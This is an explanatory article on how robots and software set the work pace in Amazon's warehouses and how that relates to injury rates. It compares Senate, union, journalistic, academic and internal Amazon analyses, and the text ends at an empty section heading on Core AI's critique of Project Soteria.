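# Injuries and human oversight in warehouses where machines set the pace of work

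## How does a robotic warehouse set the pace of its workers?

In a robotic warehouse, mobile robots carry goods to people who stand at fixed stations. Each robot slides under a tall shelving unit, or pod, lifts it and drives it to a worker, who either puts new stock into it or takes out an item that a customer has ordered. Amazon adopted the method in 2012, when it bought the Boston firm Kiva Systems, which Amazon says it later renamed Amazon Robotics. The method saves workers the walk to the shelf. It also lets software decide which item comes next and how soon, which workers used to decide partly for themselves.

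Amazon had more than a million robots and 1.5 million workers in October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*. Not all of those workers are in warehouses or on delivery routes. In its reply to a Senate investigation of its safety record, Amazon counted 1.1 million frontline employees worldwide. Most of the robots only move things. Scott Dresser, a vice president in Amazon's robotics business, told the news site Ars Technica that the company has only a few thousand arms that can grasp a product or a parcel, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expects to more than double that number during 2026, but people still do most of the handling.

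Much of the public detail about workers' pace comes from a Senate investigation, published as *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) by the majority staff of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions under its chairman, Bernard Sanders. Nearly 500 current and former workers sent in accounts, and staff interviewed 135 people. The workers were responding to a call for testimony, so they are not a random sample. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents and calls the report selective and outdated.

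### One item's path through the building

*Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), from the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, follows the goods through a site in Kent, Washington. About 3,500 people work there, and the building can handle more than a million items a day.

Staff unload goods from trucks onto a conveyor belt. Plastic bins, called totes, then carry the items to a stow station, where a worker takes an item out of the tote, turns, and places it in a pod. The worker does not fetch the tote or the pod. Software also influences where the item goes. Amazon describes algorithms that direct people to stow and pick between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and says they improve the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. The worker still has to judge how to hold the item and how to make it fit.

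The pod then goes into storage, where people make almost no decisions. At Kent, the pods fill a fenced area across four floors, and robots named Hercules move them. Employees called "amnesty floor monitors" restart stalled robots there and clear fallen objects out of the way.

When a customer orders an item, a robot brings a pod that holds it to a pick station. A projector lights up the part of the pod where the item lies, and the worker takes it out and puts it in a tote. The system determines what to pick, where to reach and which pod comes next. The worker is still needed to grip the item, since a book and a bottle of shampoo need different handling, and robots have been slow to learn this.

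Amazon built a robotic arm called Vulcan to pick items from the highest and lowest compartments. The top compartments are about 2.4 metres up, and workers use a ladder to reach them. 虎嗅网 reports that, in deployment records from January to March 2025, the arm extracted the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. But about 19.4% of requests went to people because the system failed to plan the move, and these handovers required extra pod trips. The person at the next station therefore gets the picks a robot could not manage mixed in with the ordinary ones.

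Packing varies more. Single-item and multi-item orders follow separate automated routes. At some stations, a machine measures and wraps the item. At others, a worker packs the order and closes the box by hand, while a screen shows which box to use and a dispenser supplies the tape. Staff move the finished parcels to the loading dock.

### Walking to the shelf, or having the shelf arrive

In an ordinary warehouse, pickers walk to the goods. The walking is tiring and can add up to miles over a shift, but it also gives them time between reaches, and they have some control over how much.

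Suppose a picker needs 30 seconds to walk to an item and 8 seconds to find it, take it and scan it. That is about 95 picks an hour. If robots eliminate the walk, the same person can make 450 picks an hour without moving their hands any faster. This reduces the strain on the legs but gives the shoulder nearly five times as much work. Fortune (2025) describes a similar tradeoff at Amazon, where robots eliminated miles of daily walking but at times led to higher goals for people who pick and stow.

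Ergonomists usually distinguish machine-paced work, in which the machine determines when the next task arrives, from self-paced work, in which the worker decides when to start it. A conveyor belt that never stops is a clear example of machine pacing. A robotic pick station is slightly different because the worker's own scan ends each task and a slow worker can take longer over it, but software controls how soon the next task arrives. Jobs that involve walking can also have speed targets. The Senate HELP Committee found speed requirements across Amazon's network, in buildings with and without robots, and some workers received their rates on handheld scanners.

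### Five ways to control the pace

Workers can pick only as fast as pods arrive, so a longer wait between pods slows everyone at the station, including those who want to work faster. A shorter wait allows a faster pace, but the warehouse also needs a target to make workers keep up.

The target, called the expected rate, is the number of items a worker should handle in an hour. The actual rate is the number the worker does handle. Workers at Amazon's robotic sites gave the Senate HELP Committee the figures below. The last two columns convert the highest figure for each job, assuming a ten-hour shift with one hour of breaks.

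| Job | Expected rates reported, per hour | Seconds per item at the highest rate | Repetitions per shift at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stow | 220 to 350 | 10.3 | 3,150 |
| Pick | 350 to 450 | 8.0 | 4,050 |
| Pack small items in a heat-sealing machine ("SmartPac") | 500 to 600 | 6.0 | 5,400 |

These rates come from workers' reports, and the highest figures for stowing and picking rest on few answers. Seven workers gave a stowing rate, but only one said 350, and the median was 300. Four gave a picking rate, and three of them said 350, which is an item every 10.3 seconds. The packing figure is better supported, because three of four workers said 600 and one worker supplied a photograph of a warehouse whiteboard showing the same number. Rates also differ by site and season, so no single row of the table describes Amazon as a whole. Even the lowest stowing rate comes to 1,980 repetitions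 a shift.

The warehouse then measures each worker's takt time, a manufacturing term that here means the seconds between one scanned item and the next. Committee staff who toured a fulfilment centre saw workstation timers that counted up from each scan and reset at the next. One worker told them that he had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, and that stretching, toilet visits and machine faults counted against him. Another worker had to average seven seconds.

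Takt time and hourly rate do not always imply the same pace. A screenshot from software that managers use to audit workers gave a stower's targets as 250 items an hour and 12 seconds an item. At 12 seconds each, 250 items take 50 minutes. A packer near St. Louis had a card that allowed 37 seconds a box and a target of 80 boxes an hour, which comes to 49 minutes. Both hourly targets seem to leave about ten minutes for everything other than the task. Two examples cannot establish a policy, and a worker whose takt average includes every pause would not have those ten minutes.

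Time off task covers the opposite case, in which the system registers no activity from a worker. Amazon's own definitions are narrower and have changed. In 2020, time off task began to accrue after five minutes of unplanned time between scans. By 2024, Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that it first logs "unknown idle time" when a worker is logged off without a valid reason for a total of at least 30 minutes, or is logged on but inactive. It said time off task begins only after more than an hour of this in a shift. The newer rule is looser but still depends on what the software can register as work, so a worker who spends ten minutes helping to fix a pallet may look idle.

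Managers see all of this in fine detail. One worker gave the committee a spreadsheet covering one day at one warehouse. It compared thousands of data points on units per hour, takt time and time on task with goals from Amazon's corporate systems. References in the spreadsheet suggested that managers at more than 60 sites used the same tool. In another audit, managers had to record whether a worker took less than one second to read the screen and identify the number of items.

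Amazon told the committee that each week it compares a worker's performance with that of others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this is very rare. Workers also face milder pressure. Junior managers said they had to seek out and coach the slowest people every shift. Many workstations also have games that advance as the worker speeds up. According to an internal audit tool for managers, people who play them see a 20% increase in productivity over time. Amazon replies that the games are voluntary and are not meant to make people work faster.

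The fifth control is task allocation, which means deciding who does which job and for how long. It affects the day's total repetitions more than it affects the speed of work. Nine hours at a heat-sealing machine at 600 an hour means 5,400 repetitions of one movement. Splitting the shift equally between that machine and a stow station at 300 an hour means 2,700 repetitions of one movement and 1,350 of another. Some Amazon sites rotate people between jobs. Several workers told the Senate HELP Committee that the rotation was inconsistent, or that it moved them only between the jobs with the most strain injuries, although one later reported that managers had begun to enforce it strictly.

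Software is also starting to inform the decisions managers make on the floor. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), a company announcement, describes Eluna as an AI model that helps operators make better-informed decisions. Managers who receive such advice remain in charge, at least formally. If such a system came to assign people to stations, it would control how many times a day each worker turns a shoulder, without changing anyone's hourly rate.

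### Does Amazon have quotas?

Amazon denies that its warehouses set the pace of their workers. In 2024, California fined the company $5.9 million over two warehouses under a law that requires employers to give workers written notice of any quota. Amazon appealed, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that "we don't have fixed quotas" and that the company judges individuals over a long period, in relation to their whole site's team. The Senate HELP Committee calls this a word game, and points to a January 2020 letter in which Amazon denied using quotas and then described its "target performance expectations" in detail.

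The committee and Amazon disagree more about the word "quota" than about the facts. The committee accepts that very little in Amazon's network is fixed, and that the requirement can change even for one job in one building. Amazon accepts that it has performance expectations. A whiteboard target that changes with the season is not a fixed quota, but the difference is small for a worker who has to meet it today.

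Amazon says it bases its expectations for workers on what the team at a site is accomplishing in a given week, adjusted for factors such as seasonality, so that it asks only for what the vast majority are already doing. This is a reasonable protection against targets nobody can reach, but it also means the target can rise if most of the team speeds up, whether out of worry or for the sake of a game. And if workers are ranked by speed, some will always be in the slowest 5%, however fast the group is.

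According to one internal document, however, the system in 2020 flagged people in the bottom 5% only if their actual rate was also half the expected rate or less. A stower in that group with an expected rate of 300 would have been flagged only at 150 or below. The committee did not know whether the threshold still applied. If it does, the expected rate is mostly a goal, with coaching and rankings used to push people towards it, and formal discipline starts only at a much lower rate.

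### Counting the injuries

Arguments about how this pace affects workers depend on a few official measures. US rules require employers to log a work-related injury or illness if the worker dies, loses consciousness, misses days of work, has to work under restrictions or change jobs, or needs more treatment than first aid. Such a case is called a recordable injury. A lost-time injury is a recordable injury that keeps the worker away for at least a day. After a restricted-duty injury, the worker stays on the job but cannot do all of the usual tasks, or moves to different ones.

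Whether an injury counts as lost time or restricted duty depends partly on the employer. A firm can lower its lost-time rate by preventing serious injuries or by finding light work for injured people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Whether an injury is logged at all can also depend on its treatment, so the same sore wrist may be left out if it gets only first aid.

To compare sites of different sizes, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this formula, which the Senate HELP Committee also applied to Amazon:

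injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ total hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A hypothetical site with 3,500 full-time workers would total 7 million hours a year. If it had 210 recordable cases, its rate would be 210 × 200,000 ÷ 7,000,000, or 6 per 100 full-time workers. If its workers had worked half as many hours, the same 210 cases would give a rate of 12.

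The injury rate formula uses hours worked, not output. If each worker in a warehouse handles twice as many items per hour and the injury rate stays the same, injuries per item fall by half. The warehouse is then safer per item but not per hour worked, and the hourly rate is the better measure of workers' safety.

The main injuries at issue are musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), which are damage to muscles, nerves, tendons, joints or spinal discs from sudden or sustained force, vibration, repeated motion or awkward posture. They include sprains, lower-back injuries, torn rotator cuffs in the shoulder and carpal tunnel syndrome in the wrist. According to Amazon's own figures, which the Senate HELP Committee collected, MSDs made up 45% of the company's recordable injuries in 2021, 55% in 2022 and 57% in 2023. The committee took the rise as a sign that the problem was getting worse, though the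 share could also have risen because other injuries fell.

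## Are workers hurt more often where there are robots?

Most published comparisons of Amazon's warehouses find more injuries at the robotic ones. Amazon says the reverse was true in 2022. An academic study found that robotic sites had fewer injuries that keep people off work, but many more that do not. These findings conflict partly because authors define "serious" injuries differently, but the definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement.

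### Amazon's warehouses with and without robots

*Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), by the US investigative newsroom Reveal, was the first large comparison. It used leaked internal safety reports and weekly injury numbers from more than 150 Amazon warehouses, covering 2016 to 2019. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions. In 2019 there were 14,000 serious injuries at these warehouses, or 7.7 per 100 employees, a rate 33% higher than in 2016. At the most common type of site, which ships small and medium-sized items, the serious injury rate over the four years was more than 50% higher in buildings with robots than in those without.

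Amazon did not answer that finding directly, but repeated to Reveal that robotics makes its jobs safer. According to The Verge's *Amazon rising injury rates reveal report*, the company also disputed what qualifies as a serious injury and argued that its numbers are higher because it is more generous in granting time to recuperate. That could help explain a gap between Amazon and its competitors, but it would explain a gap between Amazon's robotic and non-robotic buildings only if Amazon granted more time at the robotic ones.

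The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, found a similar gap in the injury summaries that Amazon files with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. The coalition wants Amazon's workers to unionise, so it has a stake in the result, but the injury counts are Amazon's own. Its *Primed for Pain* (2021) reports a higher serious injury rate at robotic sites in every year from 2017 to 2020. In 2019, the rate was 7.9 per 100 workers at robotic sites and 5.1 at non-robotic ones, or 54% higher at the robotic sites. "Serious" again means lost-time and restricted-duty injuries together, and the analysis covers only "sortable" sites, which ship small and medium-sized items.

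The coalition's analysis compared 46 robotic sites with 20 others and left out 34 because it could not determine whether they used robots. If many of those 34 were traditional sites with high injury rates, the true difference in injury rates would be smaller. The coalition took its list of robotic sites from Reveal and used local news stories to fill in missing sites. An error in Reveal's list could therefore affect both analyses, although Reveal and the coalition obtained their injury counts in different ways.

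The gap has varied from year to year. It fell to 14% in 2020, when Amazon suspended its penalties for slow work for much of the year. For 2021, the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* reports 7.3 injuries per 100 workers at 55 robotic sites and 5.7 at 14 traditional sites, a gap of 28%. With so few traditional sites left, a few with high injury rates could move the average.

The text of *The Injury Machine* calls those 2021 figures serious injury rates, but they match the sum of all recordable injuries in its chart. Lost-time injuries were almost equal, at about 1.6 per 100 workers in warehouses with robots and 1.5 in those without. Restricted-duty injuries were 4.9 with robots and 3.5 without. Nearly all of the gap in 2021 therefore came from people who stayed at work but could not do their normal job.

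Amazon claims the opposite in one sentence of a company article about robotics and safety, saying that its recordable and lost-time incident rates in 2022 were both lower at robotics sites than at non-robotics sites. It gives no rates and does not define the two groups. Amazon also runs delivery stations, where workers prepare parcels for the vans, and the Strategic Organizing Center found higher injury rates in that last stage of delivery than in the fulfilment centres. If Amazon counted delivery stations as non-robotics sites, robotic warehouses could be safer than that group as a whole and still be more dangerous than traditional warehouses doing the same work. Robotic warehouses may instead have become safer than those traditional warehouses by 2022. Injury rates for each type of building would show which explanation is correct.

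### Fewer injuries that stop work, more that do not

Gordon Burtch of Boston University, Brad Greenwood of George Mason University and Kiron Ravindran of IE University published the main academic study in the journal *ILR Review* in 2025. The study covers more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

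George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* separates injuries by whether the worker missed work. Severe injuries are broken bones, traumatic falls and other incidents that keep employees away from work. Non-severe injuries are sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often lead to reassignment or light duty but no absence. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than traditional centres.

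Robots could plausibly have caused both changes. They take over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, so workers have fewer chances to fall. They also leave workers with a narrower range of tasks to do at a faster pace. Reveal reported that pickers who used to handle about 100 items an hour had targets of up to 400 at robotic sites. In one of the internal reports Reveal obtained, Amazon attributed 74% of the 2018 injuries among stowers and pickers at robotic warehouses to ergonomic problems such as excessive repetition and bending.

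Amazon did not assign robots to buildings at random. Robotic sites may be newer or larger, or hire from a different labour market, and any of these could affect injuries. But the researchers found that the increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, and the winter holidays. A building's age and a local manager's habit of recording minor injuries stay the same during the week of Prime Day, so a wider gap between robotic and other sites that week points to something that changes with demand.

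Both pace and staffing change with demand. In a June 2019 report that Reveal obtained, Amazon's safety director for robotic warehouses predicted more injuries during Prime week at sites in four eastern states. The director attributed this to mandatory overtime and the arrival of 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal employees at each robotic site, and labelled both "high-risk situations". If robotic sites take in more newcomers than traditional sites, inexperience could explain some of the widening gap.

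Amazon's internal data put its highest serious injury rates of 2019 in the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday, although the company once told Reveal that injury rates historically fell or held steady in these periods. The pattern continued in 2024, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). Amazon's US sites recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day, up from 770 the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. These are counts, not rates, so some of the rise reflects more people working longer shifts.

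Burtch and his colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and preferable to an older centre. They also reported much higher targets, with pick rates in some cases two to three times those elsewhere, and a repetitive routine that burned some of them out and made others "zone out". The posts don't show how common these experiences are, because workers choose whether to write them, but they are consistent with both parts of the injury result. Not every worker prefers robotic sites. Cecilia Hoyos, who worked at an Amazon warehouse in DuPont, Washington, told Reveal that standing for ten hours making the same motions was much harder on her body than walking had been.

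The study covers only Amazon, and its last year of data is from the first year of the pandemic, when the company changed how it ran its warehouses. Greenwood and his colleagues plan to study longer periods and other industries.

### What counts as a serious injury

The comparisons so far differ in their years, their buildings and their definitions.

| Comparison | Years | Sites | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites |
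|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Sortable sites, from records of more than 150 warehouses | Lost-time and restricted-duty | More than 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | 46 robotic, 20 traditional | Lost-time and restricted-duty | 54% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | More than 140 | Severe (missed work) | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | More than 140 | Non-severe (no missed work) | 77% higher |
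| Strategic Organizing Center | 2021 | 55 robotic, 14 traditional | All recordable | 28% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | Robotics and non-robotics sites, undefined | All recordable, and lost-time | Lower, by an unstated amount |

Reveal counts a shoulder strain that puts a picker on restricted duty for six weeks as a serious injury, while Burtch counts it as non-severe. Robotic sites can therefore have more serious injuries by Reveal's definition and fewer severe ones by Burtch's.

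Suppose, for illustration, that a traditional warehouse has 4 severe and 3 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, or 7 in all. Applying the study's percentages to a robotic warehouse gives 2.4 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries, or 7.7 in all. The total is 10% higher even though severe injuries are 40% lower. If the traditional warehouse instead had 5 severe and 2 non-severe injuries, the robotic one would have 3.0 and 3.5, and its total would be lower, at 6.5.

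The result depends on the starting mix. If S is the number of severe injuries at the traditional site and N the number of non-severe ones, the total is higher with robots when:

0.6 × S + 1.77 × N > S + N

0.77 × N > 0.4 × S

N ÷ S > 0.4 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.52

So the total rises when there is more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. Amazon's ratio crossed that threshold during the study period. The table below uses the Strategic Organizing Center's tallies of Amazon's US filings, which cover warehouses and delivery stations with and without robots. The last column treats every recordable injury without lost time as non-severe.

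| Year | Lost-time | Restricted-duty | Other | Total per 100 workers | Non-severe per severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 0.48 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 0.43 |
| 2019 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.77 |
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 1.50 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.24 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 3.14 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 3.74 |
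| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.12 |

The study's percentages imply slightly fewer total injuries at robotic sites if we use the mix from 2017 or 2018, but more if we use the mix from 2019 or any later year. This is only a rough guide, since the calculation should use the mix at traditional warehouses alone.

Different definitions of injury do not fully explain why the study and Reveal disagree. In 2018, 80% of Amazon's serious injuries were lost-time cases, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023). If a traditional site had 100 serious injuries in that mix, the study's percentages would imply 48 lost-time injuries and about 35 restricted-duty injuries at a comparable robotic site, or 83 in total. With the 2019 mix of 65 lost-time and 35 restricted-duty injuries, the total would be 101. Reveal's finding implies more than 150. The remaining gap must have another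 cause, such as the buildings in each sample or any adjustments the researchers made for differences between them. For example, if the study's traditional group included warehouses for bulky goods, heavy lifting there could have made robots look more protective than they do among sortable sites.

Amazon changed how it handled injured workers, which complicates the study further. Around 2018 and 2019 it introduced "temporary light duty", a programme of other work for people who could not do their normal jobs. Some tagged photos to help train machine-learning systems, and others went on loan to charities. In an August 2019 email that Reveal obtained, Marla Corson, then Amazon's safety director for robotic warehouses, wrote that the programme could cut lost-time injuries and workers' compensation costs by 70% if the whole network adopted it. Amazon later told members of Congress that it did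 not create light-duty work.

The programme can be good for workers, who keep their regular pay. But it also causes severe injuries to be counted as non-severe without making them any less serious. If robotic sites adopted it earlier or used it more, they would record fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones even if the robots had no effect on safety. Near the break-even ratio of 0.52, a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in non-severe ones cancel out, as they would if sites had only relabelled their injuries. Knowing when each warehouse started the programme would help separate the two explanations. Relabelling cannot explain the higher combined rates that Reveal and the Strategic Organizing Center found, because moving an injury between categories does not change the total.

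The term "non-severe" also makes these injuries sound milder than they often are. In 2024, Amazon's 36,694 lost-time and restricted-duty injuries kept workers off the job or on restricted duty for about 1.9 million days, an average of 52 days per injury. In four out of five cases, the worker was put on restricted duty and lost no time. For 2022, the Strategic Organizing Center put the average at 55 days in Amazon's warehouses and 45 in other companies' warehouses, and took this as a sign that Amazon's injuries were worse. But the average would also be higher if Amazon gave workers longer to recover, as the company says it does.

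### Have Amazon's injury rates fallen?

Amazon's US injury rate has fallen, but the size of the fall depends on the starting year. The rate fell 33% between 2019 and 2024, from 9.0 injuries per 100 workers to 6.0. The fall is 20% if measured from 2017 and 9% if measured from 2020. Amazon usually measures from 2019, which the Senate HELP Committee calls an outlier because the rate had climbed steeply in the two years before. The Strategic Organizing Center prefers 2020, an unusually low year, because it was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. Keeping that promise would require a rate of 3.3, and the 2024 rate was more than 80% above that.

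For 2025, Amazon reports that its global recordable rate has fallen by 43% over six years and its lost-time rate by 70%. These figures include operations outside the US, so they are not a continuation of the US series.

The US filings may help in interpreting the larger of the two numbers. Between 2019 and 2024, lost-time injuries fell from 5.1 to 1.2 per 100 workers, while restricted-duty injuries rose from 2.7 to 4.5. The combined rate fell from 7.8 to 5.7, or by a little over a quarter, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the fall in lost-time injuries alone.

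Musculoskeletal disorders have fallen at about the same pace as the US total. Amazon says their rate fell by 32% over the five years to 2024, though they still made up about 57% of recordable injuries.

The improvement was uneven. In *Failure to Deliver*, 396 of the 1,026 sites that reported in both 2023 and 2024 had a higher injury rate in 2024, and the combined rate at those 396 sites rose from 5.7 to 7.1. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because injury rates at single sites vary by chance. Some would rise even in a year of overall improvement, and combining only the sites where rates rose will naturally show an increase.

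Amazon kept adding robots through these years while its company-wide injury rate fell, which is evidence against the idea that more robots must mean more injuries. But this does not show that robots caused the fall, because Amazon also changed its workstations, training and treatment of injured workers over the same period.

### Which warehouses should Amazon be compared with?

Comparisons between Amazon and other companies are weaker evidence about robots, because the companies also differ in their products, staff turnover and record-keeping. These comparisons do help show whether Amazon's overall injury rate is unusual, but the answer depends on the benchmark.

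Amazon compares its injury rate with the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees. In 2023 that average was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 6.54 at Amazon's warehouses and 4.8 across warehouses of all sizes. The Senate HELP Committee objects that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large. It also found that Amazon owned 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of that size and employed nearly 80% of the people in them, so the average largely reflected Amazon's own injuries.

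Comparing Amazon with an average that includes its own warehouses can greatly understate the difference between Amazon and its rivals. Suppose Amazon's large warehouses had an injury rate of 6, other companies' had a rate of 3, and Amazon employed 80% of the workers. The average would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3, or 5.4. Amazon's rate would be only 11% above the average, even though it was twice its rivals' rate.

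Taking Amazon out of the average solves that problem. The Strategic Organizing Center found 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024 and 3.7 at all others. Counting only injuries that led to lost time or restricted duty, the rates were 5.9 and 3.0. Amazon could fairly object that many of the other warehouses are small and do different work. Comparing Amazon with Walmart, another large retailer, partly answers that objection. *Primed for Pain* reports 6.5 injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2020 and 3.0 at Walmart's.

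The 2024 gap comes entirely from restricted-duty injuries. Amazon's warehouses had about 4.9 of these per 100 workers, compared with about 1.6 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon's lost-time rate was lower than theirs, at 1.0 against roughly 1.3 or 1.4, so Amazon prefers to cite lost time while its critics prefer the combined figure.

The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found nearly the same restricted-duty gap, 5.1 against 1.6. Amazon told The Nation (2024) that reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors code their injuries differently. Different codes could explain a gap in one category, but not why Amazon's total is so much higher, unless the competitors leave many injuries out of their logs altogether. Jay Carney, then a senior vice president at Amazon, argued this in 2020, saying that injuries across the country are "woefully underreported"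 and that Amazon's numbers jumped when it began to report more fully. If he was right, part of the gap reflects better record-keeping at Amazon.

### Injuries that never reach the log

Regulators have found missing cases at Amazon too. OSHA cited a robotic warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, in 2015 for failing to record 26 cases over ten weeks, and a site near Albany, New York, in 2022 for failing to record 11 over six weeks. The Strategic Organizing Center extrapolates from these counts to about 135 missing cases a year at Robbinsville and nearly 100 at the Albany site. Those estimates assume that the weeks OSHA examined were typical, which they may not have been. Even so, 26 missing cases in ten weeks is a lot for Robbinsville, which reported 214 injuries in all of 2017. Federal prosecutors in New York announced in 2022 that they were investigating possible fraud to hide injuries at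 Amazon.

An injury that gets only first aid can also stay out of the log. Kathleen Fagan, a physician who inspected Amazon warehouses for OSHA, told Reveal that on-site clinics sent injured people back to work when they should have referred them for proper care. OSHA later criticised a policy that let the clinics wait up to 21 days before sending someone to a doctor.

Amazon's reports say that a warehouse in Thornton, Colorado, with a high injury rate stopped using an outside clinic because of the clinic's "poor performance". The replacement advertised itself as "OSHA-Sensitive". Three of its medical staff said their directors told them to avoid giving Amazon workers any treatment that would make an injury recordable. The replacement clinic's owner denied personally pressuring them. Amazon did not answer Reveal's questions about the change of clinic, and says it records every injury that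 meets or is likely to meet OSHA's criteria.

According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Senate investigators also found that Amazon's internal count of injuries is much higher than the count it reports. Some difference is normal, because first-aid cases belong in an internal count but not in the official one. The difference is evidence of under-recording only if some of the workers counted only internally needed more than first aid.

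Surveys give an even higher figure, but it is less reliable. In 2021, 42% of 996 Amazon workers told the Strategic Organizing Center that they had missed work because of pain or injury from their job. The coalition recruited them through Facebook and Google ads, which probably attracted workers with a grievance, and their answers cannot be converted into a yearly rate.

If robotic and traditional sites fail to record the same share of their injuries, both rates are too low but the percentage gap between them is correct. If robotic sites keep better records, the gap is exaggerated. But the injuries most likely to go unrecorded are probably sore wrists and shoulders, which a clinic can treat with ice before sending the worker back to the station. Burtch and his colleagues found that robotic sites have more of these injuries, so the true gap may well be larger than the recorded one.

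## Does the pace itself cause the injuries?

Robotic warehouses differ from traditional ones in more than speed, so their higher rate of sprains and strains does not prove that speed causes the injuries. To test whether it does, a researcher would need to know how fast each person worked, what their target was, and whether and when they got hurt. Amazon holds most of this information. Two of its teams have analysed parts of it and reached opposite conclusions.

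Amazon's Project Soteria, which began in 2020, found that injuries rise with the pace of work. In 2022 Core AI, a team of Amazon economists, engineers and applied scientists, reviewed Soteria's data and found that faster workers have fewer injuries. Amazon now calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says the company never used it.

Outsiders know both projects only in part. The main account comes from the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, who learned of Soteria from testimony in a Washington State case. Amazon then gave them eight internal documents on speed and injuries, but no internal messages and no Soteria papers from before August 2020. The staff never had the underlying data, so they could not check either team's calculations.

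### The fall in injuries in spring 2020

Injuries at Amazon's fulfilment centres dropped steeply from mid-March 2020. The total injury rate, which includes cases that need only first aid, fell to 40% below its 2019 level. In eight of the 40 weeks that Amazon examined, it was lower than the latest industry average, which had never happened before.

The Soteria team studied the causes of injuries and how to limit them. According to the Senate HELP Committee, it collected more than 4 million data points on the work of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including headcount, customer demand, the weight people lifted, speed-related write-ups and earlier injuries. Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items an employee handled per hour, and the total weight lifted. People with earlier injuries were also more likely to be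 injured again.

The team concluded that pausing write-ups had helped reduce injuries. But Amazon changed several things within a few weeks, and each could have lowered the count.

| When | What changed | How it could lower recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2020 | Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates | People slow down or pause more often |
| Early March to 1 May | Unpaid time off became unlimited | Sore workers rest, or recover at home without reporting anything |
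| About two weeks after monitoring stopped | Amazon paused automatic write-ups for slow work | People have less reason to rush |
| Spring 2020 | Pandemic precautions began | Work slows, and people may avoid the first-aid room |

The Soteria team noticed that idle time rose once Amazon stopped monitoring rates, and thought the pauses broke up long periods of high-speed work. This is plausible, but unlimited leave began at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot separate the two effects. The period from May to October is more useful for separating them, because unlimited leave had ended and write-ups had not yet resumed.

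Amazon describes 2019 to 2023 as a time of surging demand and unprecedented growth. If orders were already surging in the spring of 2020, the correlations Soteria found would imply more injuries, so the fall is harder to explain without some change in how people worked.

In October 2020, Amazon resumed writing workers up for working too slowly. In 2021 its US recordable injury rate rose again, and the gap between robotic and traditional sites widened. Both changes would be expected if pace affects injuries, especially where robots bring the work to people. But by 2024 the company-wide rate was below its 2020 level with speed discipline in force, so Amazon can also reduce injuries without suspending that discipline.

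### Write-ups and time off

The Soteria team found that in some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first speed-related write-up and more than doubled after a second one or a final warning. The team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal were the reason. Workers who spoke to the Senate HELP Committee agreed, saying that fear made them work faster and less safely.

These warnings go to slow workers, though, and someone may be slow because they are new or already in pain. In 2020 the automatic write-ups went only to people working at less than half their expected rate. Core AI later found that someone handling 100 items an hour had nearly twice the daily injury rate of someone handling 250. The people who received write-ups might therefore have had about double the usual risk even if the warning itself had no effect. Soteria's model may have adjusted for some of this,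 since its variables included work rate and past injuries.

The finding on time off has a similar problem. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time (vacation, paid leave or unpaid leave) was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team warned that cutting unpaid leave from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reporting by 25%. Based on the average relationship, losing those 14 hours would raise the likelihood by only about 16% (1 ÷ 0.85^(14/15) ≈ 1.16), so the team must have thought that unpaid leave mattered more than other kinds, or used a different model for the forecast.

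Having leave to spare could reduce the number of reported injuries in two ways. A picker can use it to rest a sore wrist before it becomes an injury, or to stay at home with an injured wrist and tell nobody. People with little leave left may also have used it up because they were already unwell. An Amazon document on a later Soteria proposal raises a related possibility, that some workers with low leave balances are prone to injury whatever their job.

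### Core AI's case against Soteria

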